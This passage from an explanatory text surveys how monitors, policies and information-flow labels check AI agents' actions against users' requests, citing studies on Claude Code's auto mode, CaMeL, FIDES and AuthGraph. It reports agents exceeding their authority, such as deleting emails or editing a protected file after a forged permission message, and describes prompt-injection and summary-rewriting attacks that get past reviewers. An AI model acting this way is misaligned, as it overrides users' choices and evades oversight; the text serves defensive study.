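A system can record requests and declared purposes, because people put both into words, though showing that a recorded request is the user's own takes separate evidence. It can't record a motive. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents facing impossible tasks, Ivy Zhang notes that a model's written reasoning can show that it noticed a conflict or weighed an action, but doesn't establish sincerity or hidden goals. A system that checks "intent" therefore compares an action with a request, a declared purpose or both.

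An agent's action can fit its purpose without fitting the user's request, and vice versa. The overreaching assistant went beyond Ruth's request for a list but stayed within its purpose, since she installed it to pay bills. If an employee asks the company's travel assistant to look up a colleague's salary and it complies, it follows the request but departs from its purpose.

### Attaching purposes to data

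Declared purposes came into access control through privacy rules. A company may promise to use its customers' addresses for deliveries and not for advertising, but the access matrix does not record purposes. Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, labelled each piece of data with its intended purposes and gave every request an access purpose, which the database compares with the label.

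Their purposes form a tree. In a bakery's tree, "marketing" might have the branches "marketing by email" and "marketing by post". A label lists allowed purposes and prohibited ones, and prohibitions win:

*permitted purposes = (allowed purposes and everything below them) − (prohibited purposes and everything above or below them).*

If a customer's record allows delivery and marketing but prohibits marketing by email, the permitted purposes are delivery and marketing by post. The broader purpose "marketing" is also excluded, because a program granted access for it could use the address for email.

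The comparison is easy once the system has an access purpose, but somebody has to supply it. Byun and Li relied on the user's role in the organisation, together with conditions on the role and the state of the system. A driver who looks up a neighbour's address out of curiosity has the same role as one who is delivering a cake there. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* counts it among the most serious problems of such systems that they usually treat purposes as bare labels with no further meaning, as that 2015 paper puts it. (Whether it is a crime to use permitted access for a forbidden purpose is a legal question, which the US Supreme Court took up in its Van Buren ruling.)

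### An action that belongs to a plan

In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), Tschantz, Datta and Wing defined purpose in a way that software can work with. They consider an action to be for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. They published the approach at a security conference in 2012 as *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*.

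Their model of planning is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices with uncertain results. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after an action, and a score for each action. Here the score measures how well the action serves one purpose, such as treating a patient. If a plan chooses action a in state q, its value from q is:

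*V(q) = score of a in q + γ × (the average of V over the possible next states, weighted by probability).*

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. An action can be for treatment only if it belongs to a plan with the highest possible value for treatment. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude redundant actions, whose removal would not lower the plan's value.

Their example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice. The practice has a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. He takes a patient's X-ray and sends her record to his own practice, claiming that he needed the test for a diagnosis. HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, allows disclosure for treatment, but the hospital's auditor suspects that he did it for the fee. The answer depends on the circumstances (the percentages are invented):

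| Circumstances | Could he have sent the record for treatment? |
|---|---|
| He sent the record before taking the X-ray. | No. The practice works only on X-rays, so the record was useless to it. |
| The X-ray already showed what was wrong. | No. He could have reached the diagnosis without sending anything, so the step was redundant. |
| His practice reaches a diagnosis in 70% of such cases, and another specialist in 90%. | No. The best plan for the patient used the other specialist. |
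| Both reach a diagnosis in 90% of cases. | Yes. He had to send the record to one of them, and either choice was equally good. |
| His practice was the best choice, but the test failed. | Yes. The plan aimed at a diagnosis even though it didn't produce one. |

To check a log, the auditor works out every sequence of actions that the best plans for permitted purposes could produce. If the physician's actions match none of them, he broke the rule. If they match one, the auditor still can't conclude that he acted for the patient, because a physician who cared only about his fee could have done the same.

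When a rule forbids a purpose, an auditor can use the same reasoning to clear people instead. Yahoo's email policy promised not to use the content of messages for marketing. If an employee's actions could not have been part of any marketing plan, the auditor knows that the employee kept that promise.

A refutation is reliable only if the model behind it is accurate. The model assumes that the physician plans rationally and that the auditor has the right probabilities, so a physician who honestly overrates his own technique would appear to be in breach. People also pursue several purposes at once, which Tschantz and colleagues could handle only in some cases. They designed the method for audits after the event, when an action's purpose is often easier to see.

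The idea applies well to Ruth's assistant. If she asked for a summary of her mail, no sensible plan would include a payment, so a monitor with a record of her request can refuse the payment before it goes through. If she asked the assistant to pay whatever she owes Dunmore, the payment fits the request equally well whether or not Dunmore made the repair it billed her for.

### A policy for one invoice

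Recent systems for AI agents turn a request, or an organisation's instructions, into rules about tool calls rather than modelling every possible plan. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, Progent checks each call and its arguments against conditions in a policy, and any expansion of the policy needs approval. Conseca, by Tsai and Bagdasarian, produces a new policy for the agent's current task, in a form a person can check. It derives the policy only from context its designers have marked as trusted.

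Combining these ideas for the instruction "Pay this morning's invoice from Dunmore" might give the following policy, in simplified notation:

```
task: "Pay this morning's invoice from Dunmore"

allow   read_mail      if sender is Dunmore and date is today
allow   open_file      if the file is attached to that message
allow   make_payment   if payee_account is Dunmore's account in Ruth's supplier list
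                       and amount is at most 2000.00
                       and this task has made no payment yet
ask     send_mail      if recipient is Dunmore
refuse  everything else
```

The trusted context is Ruth's instruction, her supplier list, today's date and a standing limit of £2,000 that she set earlier. The software that writes the policy must not read the invoice, because text hidden there could influence the rules. It therefore has no access to the billed amount, £1,840, and has to use the standing limit. The supplier list provides Dunmore's account number but cannot approve a payment. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source that may authorise one.

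If Ruth asks for a summary or a list of invoices instead, the policy contains no line for payments, so a hijacked or overreaching assistant can't make one, just as if the capability to pay had been withheld. The policy doesn't stop an impostor with a copy of the token, because the impostor sends its request straight to the bank, bypassing the software that enforces the policy. Stopping the impostor requires one of the identity checks described earlier.

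Like any fixed list of actions, the policy also gets in the way of legitimate work, and someone has to widen it whenever the assistant needs an unforeseen step. If the assistant can widen it alone, an attacker can use hidden text to make it do so. If Ruth must approve each change, she has to spend the morning answering questions again. DRIFT, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, revises its constraints as the task proceeds. Task Shield avoids a fixed list by checking whether each call contributes to the user's task. But a call can contribute to the task in a way that the user wouldn't allow. For example, emailing Ruth's whole purchase history to Dunmore might help to settle a query about an invoice, but she might still object.

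### Four conditions on an agent's action

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, set out what a complete check would have to cover. They start from the execution context, which contains the user's prompt, the agent's steps so far, its memory, the state of the systems around it, the sources that have authenticated themselves, and a record of who may access what. An action is secure in that context only if it satisfies four properties:

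| Property | What it requires | A breach by Ruth's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The agent pursues an objective that the user authorised. | She asks for a list of invoices, and the assistant sets about clearing her debts. |
| Action alignment | Each action serves that objective. | The assistant makes a payment while preparing a summary of her mail. |
| Source authorisation | The agent follows instructions only from authenticated sources. | The assistant obeys hidden text in a supplier's message. |
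| Data isolation | Information flows only where permissions allow. | The assistant copies one customer's address into an email to another. |

These properties define existing attacks more precisely. An indirect prompt injection violates both source authorisation and action alignment, because the agent follows an outsider's instruction and its action doesn't serve the user's task. Text that looks like a command isn't an attack if it comes from the user and fits the task. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which can be routine cleanup or sabotage depending on who gave it and why.

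No existing system has all the information needed to check the properties. Siu and colleagues describe this information using idealised functions called oracles. One identifies which inputs contained the instructions behind an action, another traces where those inputs came from, and three more evaluate the objectives of the prompt, the steps so far and the single action. Designers have to estimate all of this from the behaviour of a neural network. The framework therefore lists the evidence a monitor would need but does not provide a working monitor.

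A false invoice can satisfy all four properties. Ruth has told the assistant to pay what she owes Dunmore, the invoice contains no instruction, the payment serves her objective, and no information leaks. The properties concern whose instructions the agent follows and what its actions serve, not whether the invoice's claim about a repair is true.

### What an Intent Profile adds

In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested whether a record of purpose helps a monitor in practice. They gave a language model an organisation's policies, a description of an agent's role and the developer's configuration. The model condensed these into an Intent Profile, which lists the agent's mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. If the sources conflict, the policies override the role, and the role overrides the configuration. The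 profile doesn't include the user's request. A monitor checks the request against the profile, because users can also be mistaken or malicious.

For one experiment they built 887 test cases involving 35 invented agents. A classifier had to sort each case into one of four classes:

- benign, a request that fits the agent's purpose
- out of scope, an innocent request that doesn't fit
- abusive, a deliberate attempt to use the agent for something else
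- malicious, an attack.

The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of cases put into a class that belong there) and recall (the share of a class's cases that the classifier finds):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).*

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the four classes.

| What the classifier received | Benign | Out of scope | Abusive | Malicious | Macro-F1 |
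|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction only | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% | 43% |
| The interaction and the original policies and configuration | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% | 45% |
| The interaction and the Intent Profile | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% | 79% |

Almost all of the improvement came from condensing the original documents into the profile, even though the profile contains only what a careful reader could find in them. The classifier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needed another model to organise the information first. The remaining errors are large for a system that decides permissions. Language models also wrote and screened the test cases, although the researchers fixed the correct labels in advance and found 98 of 100 sampled cases correctly labelled.

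A second experiment used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. Its software checks what happened in each run, so the labels don't depend on a model's output. Monitors scored more than 10,000 completed runs, of which 2,480 were successful attacks. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen successful attack a higher score than a randomly chosen other run. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor given the profile reached 0.949, compared with 0.897 for one given the agent's raw configuration and 0.909 for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request.

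AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a permission system has to use one. With both monitors set to raise an alarm at scores above 0.5, AlignmentCheck did better overall, with an F1 of 93.5% against 83.8% for the profile monitor. AlignmentCheck caught 91.2% of the successful attacks with a precision of 95.9%, while the profile monitor caught 93.3% with a precision of 75.9%. The profile monitor therefore caught about 50 more attacks but raised about 730 false alarms, compared with about 100 for AlignmentCheck. A different threshold would change those figures, and Copty and colleagues found the profile monitor ahead over most of the range. Only 97 of the runs were free of attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms during ordinary work.

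Paying Dunmore fits the purpose of a bill-paying assistant, so a monitor that relies on a profile would have little basis for flagging the payment Ruth hadn't asked for. AlignmentCheck would catch it, because the payment doesn't match her request for a list. A company worried about employees misusing its agents needs the profile, because the employee's request is itself the misuse.

### Agents that do more than their users asked

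In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep a request. They collected 44 real cases and developed them into 286 tasks for a simulated environment. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and one or more specific actions that the instruction doesn't cover. In their opening example, Emily asks an agent which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. Although she loses nothing of value, the agent has acted before she could decide what to archive or delete.

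The environment did not block the forbidden actions, and every task could be completed without them. Four models ran each task at low and high reasoning effort in three wrappers, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. This rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and wrapper, but overall it was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Three of the models finished about 95% of their tasks.

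Some of the tasks included malicious instructions from an attacker, but agents overstepped more often under benign pressure. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the source of pressure, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions. They overstepped about as often when the action caused no direct harm as when it did, so a test for damage alone would have missed more than a third of the cases.

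Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. Their one-in-five result doesn't support that generalisation, because they built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong. But they counted only actions they had listed in advance, so agents may have overstepped in other ways.

Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after adjustment for model, wrapper, effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that consulting the user prevents overstepping, since cautious agents may both consult more and overstep less.

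### Claude Code's auto mode

The coding agent Claude Code used to require user approval for most commands, and users got into the habit of saying yes. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an alternative in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of the company's subscription plans since August.

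Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system decides which of an agent's actions to allow. Edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without review. For other actions, a reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's text. A separate filter looks for planted instructions in those results and warns the agent about them.

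The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. Its instructions treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't cover deleting a whole batch of them. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system brings in the user.

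Anthropic also tried a reviewer that received only the tool calls. It let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it did not receive their requests.

The company published these error rates for the complete system:

| Test | Error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far | 17% allowed |
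| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% allowed |

The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

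Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later figures from a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session with one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 prompts. They had less to lose than a real developer because they weren't working on their own code, but real users approve 97% of such prompts. The commands in this test were clearly dangerous, whereas judging the 52 earlier actions often depended on knowing what the user had meant.

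Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked the reviewer with artificial cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer contributed little to that result, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

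These are all Anthropic's accounts of its own product, even where other companies ran the tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand report of a less favourable stress test, which used deliberately vague requests. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that the test's judges considered unauthorised. Some of these actions never reached the reviewer, which allowed 70.3% of those that did. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, made most of the judgements, with some human checking, and few real requests are as vague as those in the test. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's own analysis, which found that the reviewer is weakest at judging what the user agreed to.

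### When the judge is another model

One objection to such reviewers is that they share the weaknesses of the agents they supervise. Language models can accept a false claim of permission, as Ray found when he added one to the text that models were checking. Ivy Zhang found that agents can do the same. She gave coding agents a task that they couldn't finish without editing a protected file, then sent them a forged message saying that someone had authorised the edit. With a full set of tools, GPT-5.6 Sol made the edit in 2 of 7 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in none of 7. Without the message, neither model made the edit. The samples are tiny, but they show that an unsupported claim of permission can be enough to get an agent to edit a protected file.

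Anthropic found that its reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. But without them, the reviewer can lack information it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

Another approach is to use a model only once, to write the policy, and leave enforcement to ordinary software. An attacker who can't reach the trusted context can't influence the policy, and the user can read the rules before the agent starts. But any misreading of the user's request becomes a fixed part of the policy. If the model decides that "clean up my branches" includes the shared ones, the software will allow every deletion. South and colleagues had already warned that users may not notice such mistakes.

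The objection is weaker for accidents. An overeager agent isn't looking for gaps in the review, and a reviewer that stops most of the agent's mistakes is much better than a tired person who approves nearly everything. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it lists data leaks among the actions the reviewer should never approve, whatever the user has asked for.

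If a reviewer misses 7% of attacks, there is about an even chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will get through, and an attacker can send Ruth ten emails with almost no effort. A fixed rule that the assistant may pay only accounts on her supplier list blocks payments to a stranger's account however many times the attacker tries.

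## Tracing which text caused an action

Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to read her mail and pay Dunmore's invoice. A payment to Dunmore fits that request whether the assistant took the amount from the invoice or from hidden text in somebody else's message. Comparing the payment with the request can't distinguish these cases, but a record of which text the payment depended on could. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, concludes that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it, not only because of its content.

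Information-flow control is the main way to record which text caused an action. The system attaches labels to data, updates them when a program combines the data, and checks them before the program does anything important. Dorothy Denning published the standard theory in 1976, and Kenneth Biba described similar rules for trustworthiness in 1977.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to AI agents. In the simplest version, each piece of data has two labels. One is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with it. The other is "public" or "secret".

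When a program derives z from x and y, z gets the stricter label of each kind:

*label of z = label of x ⊔ label of y.*

The symbol ⊔, called "join", combines two labels into the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted, and public joined with secret gives secret.

A secrecy label can also list the people who may read something. Joining two lists keeps only the names on both. If Ruth and her accountant may read the payroll, and Ruth and her shop manager may read the staff rota, only Ruth may read a document that draws on both. A trust label can list everyone who might have written something, and joining two of those lists keeps every name on either.

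The monitor compares these labels with a rule before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything behind it is trusted.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second rule limits the damage from a hijacking but doesn't stop the hijacking itself. Hidden text can't make the assistant send the payroll to a stranger. The rules can also treat the parts of a call differently. For example, they may require an email's recipient to come from trusted text but let its body quote an untrusted web page.

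Labels follow the data that enters a call, so they don't cover what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes, such as the scheduling assistant's choice between slots 10 and 11 in the earlier example. Costa and colleagues proved that their system stops direct leaks of labelled data, but they accepted this gap. To close it, they would in effect have to stop the agent from making any publicly visible change after it had read something secret.

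### Why one email can taint everything

The code of an ordinary program shows which inputs each result depends on. If a function adds two prices and ignores the customer's address, the total doesn't need the address's label. A language model computes its output from the whole context, and nobody can reliably tell from the output which passages affected it. A cautious system therefore gives the output the strictest labels in the context. After the assistant opens one supplier's email, everything it writes is labelled untrusted, including a payment whose details Ruth typed herself.

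*Sightline* (2026) uses "label creep" to mean labels from inputs that did not influence a call. It estimates which inputs mattered and drops the labels of the rest. With one small model as the agent, this removed 50.0% of the label creep, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Another approach, which Costa and colleagues credit to Siddiqui and others, identifies the influential messages and regenerates the response from those alone. Estimating influence lets the agent do more, but the system can no longer guarantee that it has kept every label it needed.

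A simpler approach is to tell the model where each passage came from and rely on it to ignore the untrusted ones. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They wrote 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action and trusted evidence determined the one correct answer. They then added a statement that either supported or contradicted that answer, and labelled its source in the text as trusted or untrusted.

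Changing only this mark changed the models' choices in 5.4% of cases when the statement contradicted the right answer, and in 1.7% when it supported it. When the statement contradicted the right answer, marking its source as untrusted mostly corrected mistakes, so the mark did work to some extent. But the untrusted statement still affected the models' choices. Five models made errors in 6.7% of cases without any added statement and in 9.5% with an untrusted contradiction. The latter rate was 14.9% when the prompt also lacked a rule about which sources had authority.

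This influence can go unnoticed when the agent's answer is correct. In one of Liao and colleagues' tasks, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an outdated note in the agent's memory said four. The model chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the outdated note, it went back to two. Tests that check only the final action would have passed the first run and missed the model's dependence on the note.

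These percentages show why designers of stronger systems keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. They don't measure how often deployed agents go wrong, because the researchers deliberately mixed good and bad evidence.

### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the mail

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model, the planner, turns the user's request into a program. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. For "Pay this morning's invoice from Dunmore", the planner might write this program, in simplified notation:

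```
message = read_mail(sender = "Dunmore", date = today)
amount  = ask_reader("What amount is due?", message)
account = supplier_list("Dunmore").account
make_payment(account, amount)
```

The payment then goes like this:

1. The planner writes the program from Ruth's request and the descriptions of the tools, before anything has opened her mail.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It stores Dunmore's message in the variable "message" and labels it untrusted.
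3. The reader model finds the amount in the message. The result goes into "amount", which inherits the untrusted label.
4. The software gets Dunmore's account number from Ruth's supplier list, which is trusted.
5. Before it runs the last line, it checks the labels. A suitable rule might require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount up to £2,000.

Hidden text in the message can't add a second payment or an email to a stranger, because the program is already complete. It can still mislead the reader into reporting £1,990 instead of £1,840, which would make Ruth overpay Dunmore by £150. The program protects the sequence of actions, but the accuracy of the values depends on the rules for checking them.

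According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the drawback is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. If Ruth asks the assistant to do whatever is on her to-do list, nobody can write the plan until someone has read the list. The assistant also can't notice that Dunmore's account number has changed and decide to write to ask why, unless the planner foresaw the change.

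### FIDES: opening a message at a price

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, also keeps untrusted text in variables, but it lets the planner choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's labels with those of the planner's context. It hides only the parts that would make the context's labels stricter, so the planner can still use the trusted parts.

If Ruth then asks the planner to forward a message to her accountant, it can pass on the variable without reading the message. It can also have an isolated model read the message and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES records this format in the label, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little for an attacker to insert an account number. A rule may therefore accept such an answer where it would refuse free text. However, if the question is whether Dunmore's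 invoice is due today, a forged "yes" may be enough to trigger a payment.

Finally, the planner can open the variable and read the message itself. This makes the planner's context untrusted, and from then on the monitor refuses consequential actions or asks Ruth to approve them.

FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, the public test environment described earlier, when it ran with suitable rules. Attacks worked against it as they did against other designs once those rules were switched off, so the labels and variables protect an agent only when the system enforces rules that use them.

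Neither CaMeL nor FIDES is designed to catch an overreaching assistant. If Ruth asks for a list of unpaid invoices and the planner decides to pay one, no untrusted text caused the decision, so the labels give no reason to block the payment. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control doesn't prevent a model from misunderstanding its user.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from such defences at up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, measured a similar loss when they ran CaMeL with GPT-4o. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 53% of its tasks, compared with 79% without a defence, and took about nine times as long. On AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed none. Wang and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but the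 failure on AgentDyn is to be expected if the plan must be complete before the agent reads anything.

FIDES reduces task completion less. Costa and colleagues found that it completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o than a simple agent under the same rules, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. With the rules switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the simple agent because of its extra machinery.

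Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with an undefended agent are misleading, because real products often ask a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any approvals. These results are for the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks finished without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
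| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Uses labels but no variables | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia is Kolluri and colleagues' extension of FIDES. It gives the planner the labels and rules so it can avoid steps the monitor would block. It can also prompt the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but if the user doesn't notice hidden text in the email, endorsing the email makes that text trusted too.

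Labels can reduce the number of approvals, but the counts are based on a user who approves every harmless action and stops every harmful one. The approval figures for Claude Code suggest that real users are much less careful.

### A flight code from a hotel listing

A system can also let the agent read everything and check afterwards where each value came from. AuthGraph, built by Wang and colleagues, does this by comparing a graph of what the user authorised with a graph of what the agent did.

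In their main example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. An attacker has planted text in a hotel listing. The text urges the agent to use a particular flight code and to open an outside web page. AuthGraph handles this as follows:

1. A planner model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the expected calls, from searching the mail to creating the calendar entry. It also names the permitted source of each important value. The flight code has to come from the flight search.
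2. The agent carries out the task and reads the hotel listing, including the planted text.
3. Another model builds a graph of the agent's steps from the full log. The planted text could mislead this model too, so the checker takes only the sequence of calls from the graph and looks for the values in the original tool results.
4. The checker compares the calls with the plan. The agent looks at the calendar, which wasn't in the plan, but the checker accepts this as a harmless extra step. It blocks the attempt to open the outside page, which has nothing to do with the booking.
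5. The agent tries to book a flight. Booking a flight is in the plan, so the checker looks for the flight code in the results of the flight search. The search returned FL-456 and FL-789. The agent's code appears only in the hotel listing, so the checker refuses the booking.

A monitor that checks only whether the agent may book flights and whether the code has the right form would have allowed that booking. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for an invoice, where the amount may come from the invoice but the payee has to come from the user. Its system learns from examples how to use information about sources, whereas AuthGraph lists the permitted sources for each task.

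Wang and colleagues reported these results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 2% | 70% | 1% | 30% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |

The completion rates are for runs without attacks. Under attack, the agent with AuthGraph completed 58% of its AgentDojo tasks and 47% of its AgentDyn tasks. AuthGraph does better on AgentDyn than the systems that fix everything in advance because its planner can mark points where the plan may be extended. At those points, the planner reads what the agent has found and adds steps, but only with tools it listed at the start. Removing the check on where values came from raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo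 from 1% to 18%.

These percentages cover only the attacks that came with the benchmarks, and an attacker who knew how AuthGraph works could target its models. If the checker doesn't find a value in the permitted source, it has a language model judge the value. The published instructions tell that model to reject the value only if it can quote a planted instruction from the permitted source's text. Followed literally, these instructions would let the false flight code through, because the planted instruction is in the hotel listing, not the flight search. The experiments suggest AuthGraph does much better than this on the benchmarks, but its guarantee is weaker than that of CaMeL or FIDES, where ordinary software makes the final decision.

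### Cases the results leave out

Wang and colleagues excluded one kind of attack from their results. In their example, a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a software project and says her details are in a certain file. An attacker has altered the file, so the agent invites the attacker instead. In both the legitimate run and the attacked one, the agent reads the same file and sends an invitation to an address in it. AuthGraph records only the tools used and the kind of source behind each value. These are the same in both runs, so a checker that uses only this record must treat the runs alike.

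The researchers argue that these attacks don't exceed the agent's authority. The user chose to trust the file, so a defence that refused the invitation would overrule her, and would also block people with a good reason to keep addresses in a file. This is a fair description of what AuthGraph can enforce. But the user wanted to invite Alice. She trusted the file because she thought it contained Alice's address, and she would hardly agree that she had authorised an invitation to a stranger.

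The exclusion matters more if such tasks are common, and about 40% of the AgentDyn tasks ask the agent to rely on something it will read. This led to an attack that AuthGraph missed in only 2 of 60 samples (about 3%), partly because the agent often ignored the planted instructions by itself. That rate is small, but it is no lower than the 2% attack success rate that Wang and colleagues reported for AgentDyn without those cases.

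AuthGraph also can't detect an attacker who tampers with the flight search itself, because the false code would then come from the permitted source.

### When a summary takes the user's place

All of these systems depend on recognising the user's words. In a long session this can fail even if no one attacks the permission system. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation nears the limit, the wrapper has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Claude Code and Codex insert the summary as a user message, and did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in the two products.

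Software that writes a policy from the latest user message will then read the summary instead of the user's request. In the logic of "says" and "speaks for", the summary comes from the summarising model quoting the user, but the software treats it as coming directly from the user.

The researchers tested a case in which the user has already given the crucial detail:

1. The user states the landlord's account number and asks what a notice contains.
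2. The attacker wrote the notice. It gives a different account number as an ordinary piece of data and contains no instruction to the agent.
3. The conversation reaches its limit, and one of two recent OpenAI models summarises it.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

Progent, the policy system, then wrote a policy for the payment. With GPT-4o as the policy writer, the policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. With the newer GPT-5.5, the figure was 59%. When Progent read the user's own messages instead of the summary, the policy never allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

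This could happen even with accurate summaries. They listed the account number from the notice next to the one from the user, and the policy writer permitted both. Better summaries would be of limited help because, as noted earlier, models rarely flag planted account details. In a further test, an agent working under the policies from the summaries completed the transfer to the attacker's account in 33 of 80 runs.

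The original Progent writes its policy once per session, so a later summary can't influence the policy. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, because an agent could complete only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks under its first policy, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy each time. Their results therefore apply to this modified version, which, like the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, judges actions against the conversation so far.

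They also tested Codex's reviewer directly, and it approved 5 of 33 payments when they rewrote a stored summary to attribute the attacker's payment to the user. In October 2026, OpenAI changed the software to attribute summaries to the assistant, and the new version approved none of the 33.

### Keeping the user's exact words

The repair is to give the policy writer only what the user typed. The agent still reads the summary, which it needs to continue its work.

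The system tags each user message on arrival with a message authentication code that covers its text, session and sequence number. At compaction, trusted software copies all the tagged messages word for word and computes a second code over the complete list. Before the policy writer reads anything, a gate checks both kinds of code and the order and number of the messages. If any check fails, the policy writer receives nothing and the agent may not make tool calls until the next valid request.

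Each check stops a different attack. The tags stop an attacker from forging a message from Ruth. The code over the list stops him from repeating an old one, such as last month's "Pay Dunmore". The count stops him from leaving out her latest message, which might be "Cancel that payment". An attacker can still disrupt the work by damaging the records, but he can't change what the policy writer treats as the user's request. The checks take less than half a millisecond per request.

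Fei and colleagues ran 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions with different combinations of texts:

| What the policy writer read | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Authenticated user messages | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Authenticated user messages | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
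| Authenticated user messages | Authenticated user messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, without compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

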